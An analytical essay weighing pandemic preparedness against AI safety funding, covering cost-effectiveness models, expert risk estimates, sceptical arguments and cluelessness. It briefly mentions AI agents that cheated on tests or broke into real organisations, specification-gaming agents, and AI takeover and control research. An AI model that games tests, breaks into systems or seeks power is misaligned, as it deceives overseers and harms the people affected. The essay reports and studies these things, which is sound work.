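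Funders have begun to treat pandemic preparedness as part of AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, lists "AI Resilience" as one of its three initial priorities. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the programme covers the safety of AI models and preparedness for both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes in 2026, compared with grants of about $7.6 million in 2024.

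The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion in March, gives it a financial interest in AI succeeding. Resilience is convenient for an AI developer because it addresses some of the danger without requiring anyone to slow down. Similarly, Wiblin says that "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that help defenders, lets people take safety seriously without seeming opposed to progress, and he worries that they talk about it more than they do it. A filter works equally well whoever pays for it, but people who think AI is advancing too fast shouldn't accept resilience as a substitute for slowing down.

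### Are the two still rivals?

Preparedness and AI-focused work now overlap. Screening DNA orders and detecting new pathogens belong to both, so a donor can support them without choosing between the two fields. But most projects belong mainly to one. Examples include research on deceptive AI, preparation for natural flu, and growing mushrooms on wood as emergency food. The two fields therefore still compete for people and money.

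The overlap also narrows the gap between the AI risk and the risk that biodefence addresses. In the earlier example based on Cotra's figures, the AI risk (25%) was 12.5 times the biological risk (2%), but the biological figure excluded attacks by a misaligned AI. If a fifth of the AI risk came from such attacks, biodefence would address 7 percentage points of risk (the original 2 plus 5 from AI), and the total AI risk would be about 3.6 times that (25 ÷ 7). The one-fifth share is invented, and the real benefit would be smaller because an AI could switch to another plan. Biodefence would also do little about other AI dangers, such as coups or a gradual loss of human control.

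Fast progress affects the choice of projects within each field more than the choice between fields. It favours projects that can be finished sooner, such as a stockpile that governments can build by 2028 over a vaccine programme that will take fifteen years, or safety tests that developers can use next year over a theory of alignment that may take decades.

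## How do the two compare when numbers are put on them?

Denkenberger and colleagues have made the most direct attempts to compare resilience with AI safety research. Their 2022 paper covers resilient foods, which need little or no sunlight, and their 2021 paper covers backup plans for losing electricity and industry. Both papers estimate how much of humanity's long-term potential an extra dollar would save. Neither covers vaccines, respirators or clean air, so the results don't apply to pandemic preparedness.

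### How the models work

Nobody knows the right value for inputs such as the yearly chance of nuclear war, so Denkenberger and colleagues gave each input a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer drew a value from each range and calculated the benefit per dollar, repeating this up to 32,000 times to produce a spread of answers. "84% confidence" means that resilience did better than AI safety in about 84% of the draws.

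With average inputs in one version of the food model, full-scale nuclear war has a 0.6% chance of happening each year, and plans made now stay useful for 20 years. A war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, and the plans would prevent 30% of that loss. The plans would therefore save about 1.5% of humanity's potential (0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30) for roughly $100 million. The model also includes the plans' benefit in smaller disasters that cut food production by about 10%.

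For AI, Denkenberger and colleagues adapted earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. Their inputs imply a risk of AI catastrophe of about 5% over the next century. They assume that doubling all AI safety work would prevent 3% of such catastrophes, and that about 500 researchers will be working on the problem when dangerous systems arrive. In their model, one extra researcher now achieves 1.4 times as much as the average researcher and brings others into the field, for 2.3 people in total. The reduction in risk is 0.05 × 0.03 ÷ 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.00001, or one chance in 100,000, for a career that costs $6 million. The simulation samples the full range of each input and puts food and AI closer together than these averages do.

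Each paper has two versions. For the food paper, Denkenberger and colleagues sent a survey to 32 global catastrophe researchers, and eight answered, including two of the paper's authors. Denkenberger chose most of the other inputs for that version, and Sandberg chose the inputs for the alternative. For the industry paper, Denkenberger and colleagues polled the audience of a talk on the subject at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and Sandberg again chose the inputs for the alternative.

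### What the models found

In the table, a ratio above 1 means that resilience does more good per dollar than AI safety on average.

| Spending | Survey or poll: ratio | Survey or poll: confidence | Sandberg: ratio | Sandberg: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Resilient foods, average over the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Resilient foods, 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |
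| Loss of industry, next dollar | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Loss of industry, average over about $40 million | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Loss of industry, last of about $40 million | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

The next dollar spent on resilient foods looks so valuable mainly because so little had already been spent on them. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the total already spent. In 2022 that total was under $1 million for resilient foods, compared with an expected $3 billion for AI safety.

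The last row shows why the confidence figures can mislead. In Sandberg's version, the two kinds of work are equally likely to come out ahead, yet AI safety does 20 times as much good on average. Suppose one charity always saves 10 lives, while another has an even chance of saving 1 or 399. Each beats the other half the time, but the second saves 200 lives on average. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the confidence figures more reliable than the ratios, because a few extreme draws can dominate an average, but someone who wants to maximise expected value still needs the ratios.

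The gap between the two versions of the industry model comes largely from three judgements. The conference audience's answers imply that $30 million of preparation would prevent 40% of the long-term damage from a global loss of industry, while Sandberg's figure was 3%. The poll-based version also uses a higher yearly chance of such a loss (0.3% against 0.09%) and more damage if it happens (16% of humanity's potential against 7%). Multiplied together, these three differences give a factor of about 100. The audience had just heard a presentation on the subject, which may have made them more optimistic about the plans.

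Denkenberger and colleagues also estimated the cost of saving a life in the present generation. It came to $16–$12,000 for AI safety and $0.20–$400 for preparing for a 10% fall in food production, compared with $900–$7,000 for good global health charities.

In an online summary of the industry paper, Denkenberger and colleagues still wrote that AI safety was more important than resilience and should receive more money in total. They argued that a neglected field deserved its first $40 million or $100 million. Three of the four researchers have ties to ALLFED, which promotes resilient foods and would benefit from such funding. Two of the four have also published on AI safety.

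### The reviewers' objections

Three evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, rated the food paper 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst who gave the lowest rating, praised the paper's ambition but thought it would be premature to move money from AI safety based on it.

Bates objected to comparing resilient foods with AI safety and wanted a comparison with doing nothing. If the case for AI safety were weak enough, a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside it, and even a harmful food programme could come out ahead. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that they could have used a benchmark from Open Philanthropy for the least valuable grant worth making, and that their programme would look about 10,000 times as cost-effective as that benchmark. A multiple that large could mean that funders have overlooked an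 extraordinary opportunity, or that some inputs are far too generous.

One likely problem is the cost estimate. Bates called it "prima facie absurd" that spending $86 million could prevent around 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. He could not see where the budget covered spreading the knowledge, supplying raw materials or keeping distribution running after a war. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the figure covered only research and planning before the disaster, but they agreed it was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

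Bates also described Sandberg's version as a survey with one respondent, who was a co-author. The reply was that Sandberg had not seen the survey-based inputs before choosing his own. That rules out direct copying, but a few people with similar backgrounds can still make the same mistake. Four of the eight survey respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, and the model drew at random from the eight answers.

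Denkenberger and colleagues call their results robust because reversing them requires setting three to five inputs to pessimistic values at once for food, and four to seven for industry. Bates pointed out that this test never goes outside the ranges they chose. Anca Hanea, an applied probabilist at the University of Melbourne, added that the team had not tested the structure of the food model either. The results therefore hold under moderate changes within the models, but might not hold if the models were built differently.

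Denkenberger and colleagues said they chose AI safety for comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. Their stated aim was to show that resilient foods deserved investment too, not to redirect money from AI safety. The reviews cast little doubt on that modest conclusion, but much more on the exact multiples in the table.

### Inputs that have aged

The food model's figures for AI safety look out of date in 2026. Denkenberger and colleagues put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year, but in early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical proposals. A 2025 count by Stephen McAleese found roughly 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them in technical research, compared with the model's average of 500. One more researcher adds less in a larger field.

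The 5% risk of AI catastrophe is also far below the 20–30% that Ajeya Cotra gave in 2025. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that food plans would stop being useful once advanced AI arrives. The plans last about 20 years on average in their survey-based version and about 75 years in Sandberg's.

The next table shows roughly what happens to the ratio for the 100-millionth dollar when these inputs change one after another.

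| Inputs | Survey-based ratio | Sandberg's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 6 | 4 |
| AI risk of 25% instead of about 5% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Also 1,000 AI safety researchers instead of 500 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Also food plans that stay useful for only five years | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The adjustments are crude, and others would have the opposite effect. For example, the survey-based version counts only accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, leaving out deliberate war and any war involving China. Still, plausible updates can reverse the published ranking for the last dollar, so the 84% is not reliable as a current estimate. The case for the next dollar is stronger, because a ratio of 100 or 400 leaves more room for error.

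### How large are the two risks?

Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are still among the most widely quoted. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. These are one person's considered judgements, and Ord stressed how uncertain they were.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters debated such risks for months. In the results, published in 2023, the median specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For engineered pathogens the figures were 1% and 0.01%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which is narrower than Ord's definition, so part of the difference from his estimates comes from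 the definitions used.

In a smaller project in 2024, the institute paired people worried about AI with sceptics and asked them to find the source of their disagreement. After months of argument, their views had barely converged. The worried group still put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Superforecasters' record gives some reason to listen to them, though they did badly on AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests that both groups expected powerful AI too late, but it doesn't show how dangerous such AI will be.

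Later surveys cover one risk at a time. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the median expert estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. An epidemic of that size would fall far short of extinction, so the figure can't replace the 1–3% that Cotra used.

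### The sceptics' case

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges one of the main arguments for thinking AI risk is high. The argument starts from the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad replies that the argument needs a much stronger claim, that AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

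Supporters often point to cases where training produced the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, hoarded keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were simple systems and modern language models understand human values far better. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and explained why.

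What a model writes in a conversation is weak evidence of how it will act when working on its own. The models behind the AI agents that cheated on tests or broke into real organisations in 2026 could presumably have explained why this was wrong. But those incidents don't show AI systems trying to rule the world, and Thorstad is right that the step from misbehaviour to permanent disempowerment needs its own argument.

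Some researchers have tried to give that argument a mathematical basis. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simplified model, most ways of assigning value to outcomes favour staying switched on, because being switched off is a single outcome while staying on leads to many. Thorstad imagines adding a huge set of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. He concludes that we can learn little about the values training will produce by counting possible values. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open what values training will produce.

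Thorstad doesn't offer a probability of his own. Rejecting an argument for a 25% risk is a reason to lower the estimate, but it doesn't establish that the risk is 1%. His scepticism doesn't favour biosecurity in particular either, because he also doubts the evidence for extinction by disease. He suggests that doubts about speculative risks may make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive.

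### The break-even point

Dividing the AI risk by the biological risk gave 12.5 for the middle of Cotra's ranges, but that simple ratio ignores the chance that humanity avoids one catastrophe and suffers the other. Suppose the AI risk is *a*, the biological risk is *b*, and the two are independent. Humanity survives both with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Removing a share *t* of one risk raises that probability by:

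AI: *a* × (1 − *b*) × *t*

Biology: *b* × (1 − *a*) × *t*

With an AI risk of 25% and a biological risk of 2%, the gain from removing a share *t* of the risk is 0.25 × 0.98 × *t* = 0.245*t* for AI and 0.02 × 0.75 × *t* = 0.015*t* for biology. To match a dollar spent on AI work, a dollar spent on biosecurity must remove about 16 times as large a share of biological risk as the AI dollar removes of AI risk. This is more than the ratio of the two risks, 12.5, because preventing a pandemic achieves less when there is a 25% chance that AI ends humanity's prospects anyway.

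If the AI risk is only 1%, the order reverses, with a gain of 0.0098*t* for AI and 0.0198*t* for biology. Biosecurity work can then be half as tractable as AI work and still do as well.

| Estimates | AI risk | Biological risk | Times as tractable biosecurity must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of Cotra's ranges | 25% | 2% | 16 |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3.3% | 3.2 |
| Specialists, 2022 tournament | 3% | 1% | 3.1 |
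| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 |
| Sceptical about AI only | 1% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Sceptical about biology only | 25% | 0.03% | 1,100 |

The superforecasters thought both risks were small, but their estimates support AI work more strongly than Cotra's do. General scepticism about existential risk is therefore not a reason to move from AI to biosecurity. The case for moving has to rest on doubting AI risk more than biological risk, on biosecurity being more tractable, or on its benefits to people alive now.

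### Could biosecurity be 16 times as tractable?

If doubling the number of people in either field removes the same share of its risk, the effect of adding one person is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. AI safety has about 1,100 people, so biosecurity would be 16 times as tractable if only about 70 people were working on defences against the worst cases. IFP counts fewer than 50 people securing DNA synthesis, so a total near 70 is conceivable, but synthesis is only one part of the problem, and many others work on vaccines and detection.

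There is some evidence that policy can substantially reduce biological risks. In the 2025 survey, experts estimated that compulsory DNA screening combined with safeguards on AI models would cut the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic from 1.5% to 0.4%, a reduction of almost three-quarters. But attackers capable of causing extinction, such as a state, may be harder to stop because they might not need to order DNA from anyone.

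Estimates of what money achieves vary widely. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that spending $250 billion to strengthen health systems would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biology. Their estimates of that risk, made using several methods, ranged from about 2% a century down to less than 1 in 500,000, so the cost of saving a year of life ranged from about 12 cents to $1,600. Even with the 2% figure, the programme would lower the chance of extinction by only 0.00008 percentage points per billion dollars. That is far less than either resilient foods or AI safety achieves in the models by Denkenberger and colleagues, who describe the 2017 estimate as very conservative.

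Estimates from Snyder-Beattie's team suggest that spending $1 billion on his more recent plan would halve a 2% risk. If so, it would lower the risk by one percentage point, 12,500 times as much per dollar as the 2017 programme. A large difference is reasonable, because the 2017 programme was a broad improvement to health systems, whereas the newer plan aims directly at the worst pandemics. But neither estimate comes from observing how such spending affects the chance of extinction.

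On the optimistic figure, biosecurity and AI safety are almost equal. If AI risk is 25%, removing one percentage point of biological risk raises the overall chance of survival by about 0.75 points. With the same AI risk, the researcher calculation above gives about 0.8 points per billion dollars spent on AI safety. The closeness of these results is mostly luck, because the calculation assumes that doubling AI safety work would prevent 3% of catastrophes, and any value from 0.1% to 10% is hard to rule out.

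### The other risks that remain

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) makes his point about background risk exact for a simple case. Suppose each century has the same extinction risk *r* and, if humanity survives it, a value *v*. Removing a share *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r* in total, counting all the later centuries humanity can expect to reach. The gain is therefore:

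*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The risk per century, *r*, cancels out of the value of reducing it, because a higher *r* means more danger to remove now but less future to save. Even eliminating all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life, unless later centuries are safer.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume in their estimate that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion people alive at a time. If every later century carried a 10% risk of extinction, the expected future would be about a thousand times shorter. The cost of saving a year of life would then rise from 12 cents to about $125 at the low end of the estimate, and from $1,600 to $1.6 million at the high end.

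A shorter future doesn't by itself favour biosecurity or AI safety, because survivors of either danger face the same later centuries. Many longtermists expect those centuries to be much safer if superintelligence turns out well. Preventing a pandemic before then also lets humanity reach that safer period, but only if AI turns out well, so the earlier formula multiplies the biological gain by 0.75. Someone who puts the AI risk at 90% would multiply it by 0.1.

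The formula also treats the two risks as independent, but Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that real catastrophes interact. A nuclear war could destroy chip factories and delay advanced AI by decades, for better or worse. Risks can also share a cause. Suppose an extinction-level pandemic only happens when governments cooperate so badly that AI would go wrong 75% of the time, instead of the usual 25%. Removing the 2% biological risk would then raise survival by 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.5, and biosecurity would have to be about 47 times as tractable as AI work to match it.

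## Does robustness survive uncertainty about the far future?

The break-even calculations include humanity's survival as a gain. Survival is plainly good for people alive today, but longtermists care mostly about the thousands or millions of years that would follow, and nobody knows whether those years would contain more good than bad. So even a vaccine certain to stop an extinction-level pandemic may lack outcome robustness.

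### When ignorance cancels out and when it doesn't

Every action has effects that nobody can foresee. Helping a stranger across the road may, by delaying a few drivers, change which children they conceive and whether a war starts a century later. In a 2016 paper on cluelessness, Hilary Greaves argued that this sort of ignorance is mostly harmless. We have no reason to think that helping the stranger is more likely to lead to a war than walking past, so the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. She calls this simple cluelessness.

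Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when there are systematic reasons to expect good long-run effects, other systematic reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, changes the size of later populations. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might put more strain on land and climate. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

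In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Effective altruists usually assume that the nets do more good. But the nets may also slightly raise or lower the chance of an existential catastrophe, and even a tiny change in that chance could outweigh the lives the nets save. If a donor's range of reasonable probabilities includes both possibilities, the decision rule called maximality permits a gift to either charity.

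Preparedness faces the same problem. A society that comes through a severe pandemic intact keeps its working institutions, which probably helps it handle later dangers. It also keeps its chip factories running, so dangerous AI may arrive sooner than it would have after a collapse. Each of these effects has a mechanism behind it, so treating them as random noise would be a mistake.

### Is survival good for the far future?

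The long-run value of preventing extinction depends on two quantities:

long-run gain = reduction in extinction risk × (value of the future if humanity survives − value if it doesn't)

Suppose a vaccine programme lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10,000, and the difference in brackets could be between −20 and +100 on some scale. The gain is then between −0.002 and +0.01. Doubling the programme's effectiveness changes the range to −0.004 to +0.02. Greater effectiveness widens the range in both directions, so it can't raise the lower end above zero.

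The second value in the brackets needn't be zero either. If humans died out, wild animals would go on living, another intelligent species might evolve, and an alien civilisation might eventually use the stars that humans would have settled.

There are good reasons to be optimistic about the future if humanity survives. People live longer than they used to, far fewer children die of infectious disease, and many societies now give moral weight to groups they once ignored. Most people try to make life better for themselves and their families, and very few set out to make the world worse. The main reason for pessimism is that progress has often left out those with no say in it. Industrial societies invented factory farming, and some grew rich partly on slavery. If future economies run on digital minds that can suffer, the owners of those minds may have the same incentive to ignore their suffering,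 possibly on a far larger scale.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, questions whether anyone can project such trends over millions of years. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years out. It argues that if we knew nothing about the distant future, we should think good and bad futures equally likely, and the expected value of survival beyond the present generation would be zero.

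The preprint applies this idea to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of what it costs to save a life-year through biosecurity. They assumed that extinction would destroy 10^16 life-years. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, with 50 years each, leaves 4 × 10^11. The cost per life-year therefore rises 25,000-fold, and even their lowest figure, 12 cents, becomes about $3,000. The preprint puts the cost per life-year for the best global health charities at about $100.

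However, even very slight optimism changes the result. If the 10^16 life-years would be good with probability *p* and equally bad otherwise, their expected value is (2*p* − 1) × 10^16. At *p* = 50.1%, that equals 2 × 10^13 good life-years, fifty times the total remaining for people alive today, and the lowest cost falls to about $60. *Axiological Cluelessness* suggests that 50.1% could be enough for biosecurity to beat the charities.

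That calculation requires a single probability. Someone whose credence runs from 40% to 60% gets an expected value anywhere from minus 2 × 10^15 to plus 2 × 10^15 life-years. The benefit to people alive now is far too small to settle the sign, as with the ten certain lives in the peace-talks example. Complex cluelessness is therefore a more serious problem than an expected far-future value of zero, which would let the vaccine's present benefits decide the matter.

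### AI takeover involves a different comparison

Greaves and MacAskill point out that their argument for AI safety doesn't depend on survival being good. If AI systems took over and built a lasting civilisation of their own, a civilisation would exist with or without the takeover, and safety work would try to make it a better one. The expected gain from that work is the reduction in the probability of a takeover multiplied by the difference in value between a human-led future and an AI-led one.

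The next table uses invented values, where zero is a future without civilisation. For now, it leaves out that people who survive a pandemic might still lose control to AI.

| View | Human-led future | AI-led future | Gain from preventing extinction by pandemic | Gain from preventing AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about humans | 100 | 10 | +100 | +90 |
| Gloomy about both | −10 | −50 | −10 | +40 |
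| Hopeful about AI | 100 | 150 | +100 | −50 |

Someone who expects the human future to contain more suffering than happiness can still support AI safety, as the second row illustrates, but has no long-term reason to support pandemic preparedness. Someone who thinks AI systems might live better lives than humans, or govern more wisely, has reason to doubt work that keeps humans in charge. So neither kind of work is outcome-robust on every view, and different views count against each.

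The two comparisons are also linked. If survivors of a pandemic face a 25% chance of AI takeover, the value of surviving is 0.75 × (human-led future) + 0.25 × (AI-led future). If a human-led future is worth 100 and an AI-led one −400, that comes to −25. The earlier break-even formula avoided this problem by assuming that the future after an AI catastrophe would have zero value, not negative value. Anyone who fears that AI could make the future worse than nothing therefore needs a view about AI before judging that a vaccine is good for the long term.

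### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks the trouble goes deeper than disagreement about values. His argument concerns impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks it into three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that it has better total consequences. More exactly, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of you, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
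2. If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no reason to expect either action to come out ahead, or to expect a tie. The two actions are then incomparable.
3. Our understanding of any two actions' total consequences is that coarse, because there are important possibilities that we haven't thought of and others that we can picture only vaguely.

He concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds, but that honesty, compassion and loyalty can still guide us.

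"AI takes over" is an example of a possibility that people picture only vaguely. It covers a universe full of paperclip factories and one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of everything within reach. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, illustrates the problem with research on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from systems with bad goals. He sorts the future into four categories, gives each a range of values, and checks whether the research does good throughout those ranges. Here are two of his cases:

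| Future | Change in its probability | Value in case 1 | Value in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with its own goals settles space | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1.0 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Total effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research has the same effect on the probabilities in both cases, making an AI takeover less likely. The two cases differ only in the value of a future run by benevolent humans. In other cases, the research backfires by making AI companies complacent.

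DiGiovanni admits he made the numbers up, and says nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. Ranges this wide almost guarantee his conclusion, so the dispute is about whether the evidence supports something narrower. Greaves and MacAskill think it does. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one under which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that this understates how badly such work could backfire.

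Respirators do better than AI control on one part of this test, because engineers can narrow the range of estimates for how well a mask works. They do no better on the rest, because the value of a human-led future is just as uncertain, and a stockpile that keeps society running also affects when and where people build advanced AI. If DiGiovanni is right about cluelessness, the long-term case for preparedness fails along with the long-term case for AI safety, so nobody can fairly use his argument against AI work alone.

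### Why he rejects the usual safe bets

Longtermists have proposed several strategies meant to work even if the future is hard to predict. The first is to do broadly useful things that have worked before. An altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and careful thought would probably have helped the next two centuries. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks it is weak evidence about a civilisation of superintelligences spread across many planets, where different forces may determine who flourishes. The historical example is also less clear if animals count, because peaceful, prosperous societies went on to build factory farms.

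Another approach is to trust simple arguments, such as "people who are better informed make better decisions", because they have fewer steps that could be wrong. DiGiovanni agrees that any particular complicated side effect is unlikely, but there are very many possible side effects, and we have no reason to think their combined effect is small.

Preventing lock-in looks more promising. Extinction and AI takeover could happen soon, and their effects would last, so an altruist needs to forecast only a few decades ahead and can rely on the result persisting. But the control example was about such events. People may misjudge which lasting outcome is better, or accidentally push the world towards a different one. MacAskill's advice to keep options open and build up knowledge faces a similar objection. Building a movement can draw attention to a dangerous technology, and later generations may lose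 or misuse the resources they inherit.

DiGiovanni's objection is least convincing for forms of capacity-building that attract little attention, such as saving money and doing unpublished research. He suggests that savers might miss an urgent opportunity or encourage others to do so. That could happen, but it seems a weak reason for having no view about whether to save.

### Replies

In August 2026 the EA Forum, an online discussion forum for effective altruists, devoted a week to the argument (*Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026). An essay competition drew 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, gave three main prizes but did not award the prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding reply. They reported that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni wrote the argument and Clifton had worked with him on related ideas, so the judges' verdict is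 only modest evidence that the argument withstood the criticism.

A common reply is that the argument would rule out ordinary decisions too. Nobody can foresee everything that might follow from eating a sandwich, but it would be silly to suspend judgment about whether to eat one. DiGiovanni answers that the sandwich is good for the eater under any sensible way of filling in the missing details, while the verdict on a far-future project depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill them in. Critics respond that forecasting gets gradually harder, from dice to elections to the distant future, and that he has no principled place to draw a line. He may not need an exact line, since a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. But he does need to show that every realistic option for improving the far future is clearly too uncertain to judge, which is a very strong claim.

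One entry tested that claim by starting with an easy case and making it harder. Nearly everyone who thinks extinction is bad would refuse to press a button that guaranteed it. The next case is stopping a group of the world's best bioengineers from releasing a virus meant to kill everybody. The attack might fail and leave humanity better defended, so stopping it could conceivably raise the risk of extinction later, but that possibility seems too small to matter. Lobbying a government to spend more on biosecurity is a harder case because it could go wrong in more ways. This method won't satisfy someone who is unsure whether extinction is bad, but it lets defenders of preparedness look for the point at which they stop being confident that an action helps, instead of arguing about the far future in general.

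Another prize-winning essay challenged the conclusion with a mathematical example. Suppose a donor takes two models of the future seriously. Project A is worth 10 on the first model and 0 on the second, B is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and C, a compromise, is worth 4 on both. The donor can't rank C against A or B, because each is better than C on one model and worse on the other. But a coin toss between A and B has an expected value of 5 on both models, which is better than C. So an impartial altruist can sometimes justify a preference even under deep uncertainty. This seems right, and it means the conclusion is too sweeping as worded. But the argument doesn't help a donor choose between A and B, which is the harder question for someone choosing between respirators and AI safety.

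Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, objected to treating comparisons as all or nothing. If ninety-nine members of a committee favour a project and one opposes it, it seems odd to report only that they disagree. He proposed measuring degrees of preference instead. The judges liked the idea but doubted that anyone could set the bounds on reasonable estimates that his measures require.

A blunter response is that preventing human extinction seems obviously better than allowing it, so perhaps anyone who reaches the opposite conclusion should give up one of the premises. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can perceive the sum of an action's consequences, so intuition about that sum deserves little trust. His reply has force against intuitions about the whole future of the universe. But extinction seems terrible in large part because it would kill everyone alive, and we can recognise that without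 knowing the sum.

### Setting the unknowable aside

Clifton's idea of "bracketing" is to set aside the effects we can't evaluate and decide based on the rest. A respirator stockpile would clearly benefit a nurse during the next pandemic, but we have no idea whether it would make the year 3000 better or worse. Its effects on the year 3000 therefore give us no usable reason for or against it, while the benefit to the nurse is still a reason to buy it. Bracketing differs from claiming that the unknown effects cancel out, because it doesn't involve estimating them.

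The difficulty is deciding which effects to bracket, or set aside. One version asks whether the action is better for each person, and ignores everyone for whom there is no answer. But a stockpile changes who is born. Some possible people would have happy lives only with the stockpile, and others only without it, so this version still counts effects on particular people in the far future. DiGiovanni adds that grouping effects by possible worlds instead could give different advice. Nobody has yet shown that one way of grouping is correct, although starting from people who already exist is a natural choice.

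Reducing AI risk still matters when we bracket the far future, because a nurse has as much interest in surviving an AI catastrophe in 2032 as a pandemic that year. Preventing either is outcome-robust, since almost everyone wants to avoid both. The comparison then depends on implementation robustness. This favours respirators over a unilateral pause or a new AI company, which might endanger the nurse instead of protecting her, but not over careful safety testing.

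Uncertainty about the far future also makes smaller disasters count for more. At the midpoints of Cotra's ranges, an AI catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would account for 2 billion expected deaths (25% × 8 billion), and extinction by disease for 160 million (2% × 8 billion). In a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people by 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause extinction. The remaining 8% chance, of a pandemic that kills at least a billion people but not everyone, adds at least 80 million expected deaths. This lowers the ratio of AI risk to biological risk from 12.5 to about 8, which still strongly favours AI-focused work.

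### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments can reach similar conclusions without any theory of cluelessness. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They judge that a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

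Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion. The reduction in risk would therefore save about 180,000 American lives in expectation (0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million). At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that comes to $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, about 80% of which would go to Americans already alive. The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

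The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence. On their other assumptions, the package would break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points.

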